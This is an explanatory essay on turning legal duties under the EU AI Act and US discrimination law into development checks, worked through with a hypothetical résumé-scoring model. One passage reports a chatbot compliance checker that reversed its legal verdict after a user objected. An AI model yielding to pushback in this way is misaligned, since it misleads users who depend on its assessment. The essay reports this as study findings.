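# Building legal requirements into the development of machine learning models

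## What it means to build a legal duty into a model

Laws now require developers to build machine learning models that don't discriminate, are accurate enough, operate transparently and respect personal data. Building such a duty into a model means turning the legal text into a check that developers can run during development, and that stops the release if the model fails. This work draws on both law and requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that determines what a system has to do. *Systematic Mapping Study on Requirements Engineering for Regulatory Compliance of Software Systems* (Kosenkov, Elahidoost and colleagues, 2024) defines compliance as a state in which a product's properties verifiably conform to the criteria in regulations. Most of the difficulty lies in verifying that a model meets those criteria.

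A hypothetical small company has built a model that scores résumés. An employer uploads the applications for a vacancy, the model gives each one a score from 0 to 100, and a recruiter invites high scorers to interview. The company trained the model on several years of old applications and recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. It now wants to sell the model to employers in New York and Germany. Nobody at the company means to discriminate, and the scores predict recruiters' decisions well. What must be true of the model before the company releases it?

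In Germany, some of the legal duties come from the AI Act, the EU's general regulation of AI systems. The Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, a category that covers AI in listed sensitive uses and AI that forms a safety part of a regulated product. The company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market, while an employer who uses the system is a deployer. According to *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), the provider's system must meet Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and go through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market. Those duties apply to hiring systems only from December 2027, but discrimination law already binds employers in both places.

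### Why nobody can read compliance off the code

A lawyer and a programmer can read through ordinary software together and debate whether a particular line is lawful, such as one that rejects everyone with less than three years' experience. The résumé model has no such lines. Its code multiplies and adds a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusted until the model's scores came close to the old decisions. The same code would score people differently if it were trained on another employer's files. If past recruiters marked applicants down for career breaks, the model will probably do so too, though no programmer wrote that rule.

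The behaviour is also statistical. "The model treats women and men alike" is a claim about rates across many applicants, so somebody has to test it on a sample, and the sample may be too small or come from the wrong population. A model that passes the test may fail it after being retrained on next year's data.

One of the limits on the AI Act's scope is close to this distinction. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes those that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". But the Act also counts some logic-based systems as AI, and legal scholars dispute how complex a rule-based program must be before the Act covers it. The résumé model is covered on any reading. Discrimination law has no such threshold and would apply equally to a recruiter working by hand.

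### Direct and indirect discrimination

Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, explains that EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It requires no intent. Indirect discrimination arises when a criterion that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, though the law allows such a criterion if it is an appropriate means to a legitimate aim. Giving lower scores for career breaks could well be indirect discrimination, since women take more of them. In US law, disparate impact closely matches indirect discrimination, while disparate treatment is a looser match for direct discrimination because it ordinarily requires intent. Deleting the "sex" field from the training data prevents the crudest form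 of direct discrimination but does much less to prevent indirect discrimination, because career breaks, first names and hobbies carry some of the same information. Meding also points to a harder case, in which a model disadvantages only people who combine two characteristics, such as older women. Whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises that as a separate form of discrimination remains open.

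### Rules and open standards

Much of the law that matters to the résumé company uses terms like "legitimate" and "appropriate", which have no number attached. These are open standards, which need judgement before anyone can apply them, whereas a rule fixes its content in advance. The AI Act has one of each for the same logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, a page in an unofficial online edition of the Act, gives the rule that providers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, as long as they control them. *Article 12*, in the same edition, gives the open standard that those logs must make the system traceable to a level "appropriate to the intended purpose". A programmer can put six months into a settings file, but someone must first decide what "appropriate" requires.

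Legislators have reasons for writing this way. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two: rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who later assesses their conduct. When a technology's risks are still uncertain, a legislature may not know enough to write a good rule. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), a paper on copyright and language models, makes that point with the example of a driver legally required to "drive at a reasonable speed", where what was reasonable is decided afterwards, in light of the circumstances. Rules can also cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should, which Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness. The six months in Article 19 would be too short on their own, since a rejected applicant may complain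 in the eighth. The article therefore makes six months only a minimum. The period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, and other laws can require a longer one.

Kaplow's analysis implies that the résumé company must interpret the law itself, because it has to release a product before a court can say what "appropriate" means. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a view among Australian commentators that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that a provision calling for judgement needs a human decision-maker. That seems right, though a developer can still automate a check for an open standard if a person has first decided what the standard requires of the particular system. The code then enforces that person's decision, which may be wrong.

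### What a harmonised standard does

Standards bodies can make part of that decision. A harmonised standard is a technical document that turns legal requirements into specifications. The European Commission requests it, the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write it, and the Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the system is unlawful has to show it. The presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the requirement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*.

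So far this helps the résumé company very little. The Commission has requested standards on ten topics, including logging and accuracy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one as published and the rest as still in development. The published one is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as setting requirements for an organisation's quality management system. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that fully follows EN 18286 still gets no presumption that its logs contain what the Act requires or that its scores are accurate enough, so it must interpret those requirements itself.

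### Controls and tests

As Kosenkov and colleagues note, regulations set criteria for the development process, the people who build or use the system, and the environment in which it runs, as well as for the finished product. Checks therefore come in two kinds. A control checks the process, for example whether a document exists, whether the system keeps a log, or whether a named person is responsible for reviewing complaints. A test measures how data or a model behaves. For example, the résumé company might score several thousand applications that it held back from training and compute the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision) divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

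People easily confuse checks on a company's process with tests of a model's behavior, partly because a program can run both. A dashboard on which forty controls have passed may contain no information about whom the model rejects, even though it looks like strong evidence about the model. A model can also do well on every test while the company has no record of which data went into it, which leaves a duty to document unmet.

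### The compliance pattern

A compliance pattern is a reusable structure that links a check to the law behind it. It has six parts: the legal duty, an interpretation of that duty for the particular system, a check, a pass mark (the value a measurement must reach to pass), the evidence the check produces, and a response if the check fails. Logging is a good first example because the duty is comparatively simple.

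| Part | Logging in the résumé screener |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | The system must record events automatically over its lifetime, with traceability appropriate to its purpose. The provider must keep the logs for a period that is also appropriate to that purpose, and for at least six months. |
| Interpretation | Every scored résumé leaves one record: time, model version, an identifier for the résumé, the score and any error. Each model version points to its training run and dataset. The company sets a retention period long enough for rejected applicants' complaints to arrive. |
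| Check | A script sends 1,000 made-up résumés through the system, some of them damaged files, and looks for their records. It also reads the retention setting and follows the model version back to its dataset. |
| Pass mark | 1,000 complete records, a working link to the dataset, and retention for the period the company has set, which may not be shorter than 184 days, the longest that six calendar months can last. |
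| Evidence | The script's dated output, the model version, a copy of the settings, and a signed note giving the reasons for the interpretation. |
| Response to failure | A release gate, an automated step that blocks a model from use until its checks pass, holds the model back. An engineer repairs the logging and reruns the whole check. |

This is a control under the definitions above, even though it involves a thousand résumés. It establishes that records exist but does not test whether the scores in them are any good.

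The pass marks come from different sources. The 184-day minimum comes directly from a rule, but any longer period depends on the company's judgement of what is appropriate, unless another law sets a longer one. The test of a thousand complete records uses the company's own list of fields, and the law supplies no such list for hiring. Article 12 prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, where the log must include, for example, the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a result. For other systems, it lists the purposes of logging, which are to identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to support the provider's monitoring after sale, and to let the deployer monitor the system in operation. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers from aai-institute, matches tools to those purposes. A log of individual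 predictions helps engineers find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour and detect drift, a gradual change in the incoming data or in the model's performance. Records of training runs and dataset versions let them trace a bad output back to the data. The interpretation in the table follows the guide's reading, which is sensible but has no legal force.

The interpretation may also be too narrow. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors don't meet the Act's requirements, as the paper reads them, when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions, because many serious failures start in the handover between them. Suppose a recruiter stops reading résumés and accepts the top ten scores every week. The screener's log would be complete, with all thousand test records,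 but nobody could tell from it that human review had stopped. This is an argument by researchers, not a ruling by an authority, but a company persuaded by it would add the recruiter's actions to its interpretation and change the check and the pass mark accordingly.

A pattern is most likely to go wrong in interpretation, which requires a lawyer and an engineer to work together. Kosenkov and colleagues reviewed 280 studies published between 2017 and 2023, and only about 13.6% considered involving both professions in developing methods for compliance.

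### Where the idea comes from

"Compliance pattern" has no settled definition, and the six parts are a working version of an older idea. Software designers have long used "pattern" for a solution that recurs often enough to be worth naming and describing. In the late 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues applied the term to formal specifications. They compiled a short catalogue of requirements that engineers commonly place on a system's sequence of states, such as that a state never occurs or that one state always precedes another. Business process researchers then adapted the catalogue to legal and regulatory requirements.

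Castellanos Ardila and Gallina, in *Formal Contract Logic Based Patterns for Facilitating Compliance Checking against ISO 26262*, did the same for the car industry's functional safety standard. They looked for structures that recur in the standard's text and wrote each one as a small template in a logic of obligations and permissions. Their "Address Phase" pattern says that a project must carry out every phase of the safety process, unless it has tailored the process and given a rationale for the omission. In slightly simplified notation:

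```
r1:  ⇒ [Obligation] address(phase)
r2:  tailor(phase), rationale(phase) ⇒ [Permission] not address(phase)
r2 > r1
```

The last line gives the exception priority over the duty. These rules are attractive because software can apply them to a project plan automatically. But the formula turns an open standard into a control, because it checks only whether a rationale exists, while ISO 26262 requires a rationale for why the tailoring is "adequate and sufficient" for safety.

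*Interaction Patterns for Regulatory Compliance in Federated Learning*, by Sellami, Bueno Momčilović and colleagues, describes four patterns for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own premises. The patterns set out who handles private data and who has to trust whom. The data provider can share the data on a promise of deletion, run the computation itself to the other side's specification, delegate to a third party that both sides trust, or isolate the data with technology such as encryption that permits calculation on scrambled values. Each pattern includes a claim about privacy that the parties can back with evidence. The researchers tried the approach with Munich, Augsburg and Nuremberg on a model that sorts citizens' feedback about online services, and accuracy rose from 77.8% with one city's data to 93.8% with all three.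 That gain is a good reason to collaborate, but it doesn't show whether the collaboration complied with data protection law.

The claims and evidence in this federated learning work match parts of the six-part pattern fairly closely, as do the obligations and formal checks in the car-safety work. Neither template covers what a team does when a check fails.

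## Finding which duties apply and breaking them into requirements

The first part of a compliance pattern is a legal duty. To fill it in, the résumé company has to know which laws bind it, in what role, and from what date. The work has four steps:

1. Settle what the system is for, where people will use it, and which legal role the developer has.
2. List the duties that follow from those facts, with the date each one starts.
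3. Split every duty into parts small enough to pass or fail a check.
4. Link each check to the provision behind it, noting the version of the text.

Teams rarely identify their legal duties and turn them into requirements in one pass. Kosenkov (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-centric Artifact-based Regulatory Requirements Engineering for Compliance by Design*, calls regulatory requirements a "natural afterthought", because nobody can interpret a law for a system until a rough description of that system exists. The interpretation may then require changes to the description, and the team has to check the revised version against the law again. In Kosenkov's research, only two of 15 practitioners who build privacy into software used a systematic approach to this work. The sample is too small to estimate how common such approaches are, but the finding is consistent with the shortage of joint legal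 and engineering work in the wider literature.

### The use, the place and the role

Under the AI Act, the relevant use is the system's intended purpose. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* points out that the Act defines this purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. If the résumé company's website offers a tool for ranking candidates, the product falls under the employment entry in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, even if the engineers think of it as a text-matching program. Article 6 exempts some systems with these uses if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their work history is profiling.

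Which other laws apply depends on where the employers are. The AI Act applies to a company that sells to German employers, wherever the company has its office. Employers in New York must follow Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination, as well as state and city law.

In the EU, the company is the provider. Its role is less clear in the US, because Title VII binds employers and employment agencies, and a software vendor may be neither. The company's customers will still want evidence about the model, since they can be sued over hiring decisions they make with it.

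Roles can also change after the sale. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer or distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is. An employer who instructs a general office chatbot to rank job applicants has probably done the third, and so has a provider's duties even if it wrote no code.

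### Building on someone else's model

Suppose the company's next version reads résumés with a general-purpose language model licensed from a larger firm. Article 53 gives the maker of that model four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

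None of these duties concerns hiring. The model's maker doesn't have to find out how the model scores women's résumés, because it didn't offer the model for that purpose. The résumé company's duties under Articles 9 to 15 still cover its whole product, including the model, whose weights and training data the company may never see.

Article 25(4) is meant to close that gap. The amended wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider and its supplier to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models. A company that downloads an open general-purpose model is therefore formally entitled to an agreement, though it is unclear how it would get the publisher to sign one. Article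 53 also exempts many open models from its first two documentation duties, so the company may have to test the model itself to establish its limits.

A separate rule, Article 25(2), covers the employer who converted a finished chatbot into a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must cooperate by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. However, this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the chatbot's terms could therefore leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and no right to the documents needed to meet them. The 2026 amendment also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines.

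Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but Article 25 won't apply until the rest of the high-risk rules do. A company that signs a supply contract before then has to negotiate test access and notice of new model versions. It needs a control that checks that the contract includes those terms, and it still has to test the complete screener itself.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules now start later than lawmakers first planned. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the reason in a recital: technical standards and national authorities were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The main dates are now these:

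| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model makers, including Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, on telling people about AI systems and AI-made content |
| 2 December 2026 | Article 50(2), on marking synthetic content, for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit |
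| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I |

Accounts of the amendment differ on when the EU adopted it because several institutions had to act. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). The regulation was signed on 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force three days after publication. The date to cite is 8 July, since it is part of the regulation's official title.

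Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the résumé company releases its screener in mid-2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, most of the duties may never apply to that version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

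The 2028 date also won't make Articles 9 to 15 apply directly to every product in Annex I. Makers of Section A products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, will have to meet those articles, except where the Commission limits a requirement that product law already covers equally well. Section B covers vehicles, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to these products, and Articles 9 to 15 aren't among them.

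### Splitting duties into checks

A paragraph of law can contain many duties. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* counts ten obligations, permissions and similar provisions in Article 10(2), which deals with data. One concerns examining the data for possible biases, and another concerns measures against them. These need separate checks because a company could examine its data carefully, find that hardly any women applied for its engineering jobs, and do nothing about it. For each provision, the company should write down who it applies to, what it requires or allows, under what condition, and whether the text uses "must" or "may".

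*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the Act's high-risk rules as a whole. It starts with eleven requirements. Seven come from ethics guidelines by an EU expert group: human oversight, robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which the Act spells out in more detail. The paper then splits the eleven into 48 smaller requirements and attaches 66 checking activities. It labels each activity as a control or a test and assigns it to one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes, and the final product.

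A count of the entries in their tables gives 53 controls and 13 tests. Many of these 66 activities have more than one target, so the rows below add up to a higher total.

| Target | Activities | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Model | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Processes | 45 | 37 | 8 |
| Final product | 25 | 19 | 6 |

Part of this imbalance comes from the Act, which requires a quality management system and extensive documentation. Even so, only four of the 66 activities test the model. One checks calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), two concern explanations of its outputs, and one fairness metrics.

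Thirteen is also a generous count, because the fairness and drift activities are closer to controls by the definitions used here. The fairness activity is for an assessor to "verify that fairness metrics are applied across protected groups", which a company could satisfy by calculating the metric, however bad the result. The drift activity is to check whether monitoring mechanisms exist. Buscemi and colleagues set no pass marks and say the mapping isn't meant to be prescriptive, so the résumé company could use it as a checklist of topics but would have to supply the interpretations and pass marks itself.

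The company would also have to check the links between the activities and the law. Where the Act was vague, Buscemi and colleagues drew on data protection law, ISO standards, an auditing manual and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. As a result, the 66 activities include setting up an independent ethics committee, which the Act doesn't require, and tracking energy use, although Article 95 leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes. The mapping also cites Article 18 for keeping automatic logs, but the rule is in Article 19. These faults are small in a research paper, but a company that copied the list into its release process would treat good practice and legal duty as the same thing.

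The worked case is an intrusion detection system at Scania, the Swedish vehicle maker. It monitors traffic on a vehicle's internal network and flags patterns that look like cyberattacks. Some activities fitted the system well. Stress testing became a trial under heavy simulated traffic, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, became a set of synthetic attacks. Low-confidence detections go to a person. Other entries are plans, such as monitoring for drift after firmware updates. The check for bias in data became balancing the kinds of attack in the dataset, which is sensible engineering but is unrelated to discrimination between people.

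The case's legal basis looks weak. Buscemi and colleagues classify the detector as high-risk because of its role in vehicle safety and critical infrastructure. Vehicle approval law is listed in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 9 to 15 don't apply directly through that route. The infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components used in running things like road traffic and water supply, and a device inside one truck doesn't fit easily under it. The checks may still be worth doing, and vehicle regulators may one day require something similar, but the AI Act probably isn't a binding source for most of the checks. Settling the detector's use and product category first would have shown this before anyone wrote the list of checks.

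### Tools that find duties automatically

A small company may want to hand all this to an online compliance checker. Most of these are questionnaires that generate a report from the user's answers about a system. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, searched for checkers as a developer would, found 45, and kept 12 that were public, popular, and based on the final text of the Act, and that did an actual assessment. They wrote six scenarios, including one about a provider's résumé screener, and entered each into the eight questionnaires among the 12, producing 48 reports.

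The tools were much better at classifying systems than at explaining what to do next. Ten of the 12 covered prohibited practices and the high-risk definition, in Articles 5 and 6. Each of Articles 9 to 15 was covered by only four or five tools, and none of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered any of them. Only four of the eight questionnaire tools told users which legal role they had. The résumé company could learn from most of these tools that its product is high-risk, but it would get little help in working out which checks that requires.

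Tao and colleagues also measured how definite and how practical the reports were. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained wording that signals doubt or a condition, such as "may". Some of that caution is appropriate because the tools often lack facts they need, but the reports seldom identified which missing fact would settle the matter. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 weren't instructions that a user could follow, and most of those restated legal obligations. The tools' makers may have intended no more than that, but users still have to break the obligations into requirements themselves.

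The study also found errors. One tool treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot-based checker gave opposite answers to the same question depending on the language model behind it, and in another conversation changed its verdict from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. The study measured coverage and wording more than legal correctness, so it doesn't show how often the tools are wrong. Legal summaries also go out of date quickly. The study's background section gives 2 August 2026 as the start of most remaining duties, but the July amendment changed that.

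TERE4AI, the open-source tool that *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* evaluates, stores the Act as a network of provisions. A language model split each provision into single obligations, permissions and exemptions, and a second model checked the results. The tool reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about the system, each backed by a quotation, which a person can correct. An ordinary program with fixed rules then decides the risk level, and a language model writes requirements for the system, citing the provisions behind each one. This process follows the four steps closely, and using fixed rules instead of a language model makes the risk classification easier to inspect.

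In the evaluation, TERE4AI produced 250 requirements for two public projects: a résumé-ranking tool and a program that outlines organs and other structures in medical scans. Five researchers in AI ethics rated a random sample of 37, all drawn from Articles 9 to 15. A majority gave high scores to all 37 for correctness and completeness, and to 35 for clarity. A majority also found 36 specific to the system.

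Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The experts who gave the ratings weren't lawyers, and they judged each requirement against the provision it cited, so a missing duty couldn't lower a score. There was no competing tool or human-written list for comparison. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between -0.13 and 0.16. It was low mainly because nearly every score was a 4 or a 5 out of 5, which leaves very little variation to agree about. The ratings show that the experts saw few serious faults, but not which requirements were better.

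TERE4AI picks the articles that apply to a system but doesn't check whether every provision within them applies. The six requirements that at least one expert marked as not specific all came from optional or conditional provisions. For two of these requirements, an expert objected that the word "must" created a duty that the law doesn't contain. The tool classified the scan program as biometric categorisation, although the documentation left 39 of the program's 44 legally relevant facts unknown. Three experts agreed that the program was high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one couldn't tell. If its maker sold it as a medical device instead, it could fall under Annex I, with a deadline eight months later. A lawyer should confirm the classification before anyone works on the 124 requirements that follow from it.

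### Why each check needs a link to its source

Linking each check to its legal source lets a team see what to revisit when the law changes. The link should give the article and paragraph, the version of the text, and whether the source is a statute, a court ruling or agency guidance, since these can change separately. For the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows additions in green and deletions in red.

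US policy on disparate impact shows why the kind of authority matters. Suppose the résumé company computes impact ratios by race and sex, and its records describe the test only as "required by US law". During 2026 the federal government turned against disparate impact in both employment and credit. The company can't tell from that note whether it still needs the test. A proper list of sources would look like this in early December 2026:

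| Source | Kind of authority | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Federal statute | Unchanged; it expressly provides for disparate-impact claims |
| *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) | Supreme Court precedent | Unchanged |
| Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) | Agency guidance on hiring tests | Withdrawal planned |
| Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 | Legal advice to the executive branch | New; it rejects the 1978 guidelines |
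| Regulation B | Federal rule on credit discrimination | Disparate impact removed from 21 July 2026 |
| Fair Housing Act, as read in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | Federal statute and Supreme Court precedent | Unchanged |
| New York City Human Rights Law | City law | Unchanged; it has its own disparate-impact provision |

The opinion came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. Its central argument is that if an employer can be liable for unequal results alone, the safest course is to make the results equal by taking race into account, which is itself discrimination. The office points to New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire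 department feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination.

The office concludes from this that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way of uncovering probable intent to discriminate. On this view, an employer only needs to show that a hiring practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and high-school diploma requirements are presumed to meet that standard. The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* presents this as freedom for businesses "to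 hire based on performance".

Critics of this position can draw strong support from the statute and *Griggs*. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma and a general intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to doing the job. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Court said that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The office now presumes that very similar requirements are job-related. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required employers to show that a challenged practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It also tied the test for alternative practices to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*, which the office relies on for its stricter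 version of that test. Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Ricci* denied that the ban on disparate impact conflicts with equal treatment, and described it as serving the same aim as the ban on intentional discrimination.

The critics have the better reading of the 1991 text. The constitutional question is harder. The Supreme Court left it open in *Ricci*, and in *Inclusive Communities* it warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision that limited claims under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances strongly suggesting intentional discrimination. The courts will have to decide whether that reasoning applies to employment, and the office's opinion doesn't bind them.

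The 1978 guidelines themselves seem likely to be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which found that no final rule had yet appeared. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, and that the change has limited practical effect on private employers. Withdrawal wouldn't repeal any statutory duty. The EEOC notes that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Applicants can still sue under the statute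 after filing a charge with the agency, although they can expect less help from it.

The credit rule removes more, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention effects and lenders and regulators had relied heavily on Regulation B, which did. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes that regulation, reasoned that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*. Defenders of the old rule answer that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it widened the Act in 1976, and that regulators had applied an effects test for decades. A lender whose impact ratio test cites only Regulation B no longer has a federal source for that test, though state law may still require it and intentional discrimination remains unlawful. States change their rules too, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI law.

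The résumé company keeps its impact ratio test. It should link the test to Title VII and New York City's law, and note the 1978 guidelines as guidance that may soon disappear. Any pass mark taken from the guidelines, such as their rule of thumb that an impact ratio should be at least four-fifths, needs a new justification.

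## Choosing a measure and a pass mark for an open legal standard

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Robustness means, roughly, that the system keeps working properly when something goes wrong around it, such as an applicant uploading a damaged file. To turn this duty into a check, the résumé company must choose what to measure and then decide how much is enough. Any pass mark is useless if the measure is badly chosen, although people argue mostly about the pass mark.

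### What to measure

Suppose the company tests its model on 1,000 old applications, and recruiters invited 100 of those applicants to interview. Accuracy usually means the share of cases in which a model gives the right answer, which here is the recruiters' answer. A model that rejects everybody is useless, but it agrees with the recruiters 900 times, so it is 90% accurate. Now suppose recruiters had invited 70 of a working model's 100 top scorers. That model picked 30 people the recruiters hadn't invited and missed 30 they had, so it is 94% accurate, only four percentage points better than the model that rejects everybody.

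Precision and recall better distinguish the working model from the one that rejects everybody. Precision is the share of the model's picks whom the recruiters also invited, and recall is the share of the recruiters' invitees whom the model picked. The working model reaches 70% on both, while the other has a recall of zero.

None of these measures can show whether the recruiters were right. If they turned down an excellent applicant, the rejection still counts as correct in the data. Agreement with recruiters is a proxy measure, which stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly. Later job performance would be closer to what employers want, but the company could get that data only for people employers hired. It will probably settle for agreement with recruiters, and it should record this limitation in its interpretation of the duty.

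Robustness needs even more interpretation. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) extended an ISO quality model for AI products and mapped the Act's provisional text to it. Article 15 alone matched nine attributes, including functional correctness, fault tolerance and integrity, so one score can't cover the article. The mapping doesn't include pass marks. Kelly and colleagues also propose "design contracts", in which a supplier guarantees a property only while stated assumptions hold. For example, the résumé company could guarantee stable scores for text files in English and German but exclude scanned pages.

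A robustness trial might then change the layout of one résumé or add spelling mistakes to it, and score it again. The trial succeeds if the score moves by no more than three points. That three-point limit is itself a pass mark, so it also needs to be justified.

### From principles to benchmarks

If the company builds its next version on a general-purpose language model, it can start from measures others have chosen. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) worked through the whole AI Act to derive tests for such models in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They collected the requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and tagged each one so that users can find the ones that apply to them. They restated these requirements as properties that machine learning researchers already study, and attached benchmarks where they could. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring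 method.

The result has six groups, taken from the ethical principles in the Act's Recital 27, and 18 technical requirements. Twelve of those have benchmarks.

| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability; resistance to cyberattack | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data; copyright; user privacy | None |
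| Transparency | Capabilities and limits; interpretability; disclosure that the user is talking to an AI; traceability of generated text | Explainability; general description; summary of evaluations; summary of risks |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias; absence of discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content | Environmental impact |

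Some benchmarks closely match the legal requirement they test. For disclosure, COMPL-AI asks a model 74 questions, some of them deliberately misleading, and counts how often it denies being human. The benchmark for interpretability matches the law much less closely. Articles 13 and 14 require that people using a high-risk system can interpret its output, but COMPL-AI measures calibration. A well-calibrated model is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident, but a recruiter using it may still not know why an applicant scored 43.

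The six requirements without benchmarks lack them for different reasons. The general description and the two summaries are documents, so a control suits them better than a test. Energy use is measurable, but the developer holds the figures for training, so COMPL-AI collects them on a form. Explainability is a real gap, because Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for explaining a language model's output or for measuring how good an explanation is.

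Corrigibility may not belong on the list, because it comes from a factor for adding new high-risk uses under Article 7, not from a duty on providers. The factor is whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome.

COMPL-AI lists no technical requirement under human oversight, the first row, because it examines a model in isolation. That row matters most to the résumé company because its product depends on a recruiter who reads the résumés and sometimes overrules the score.

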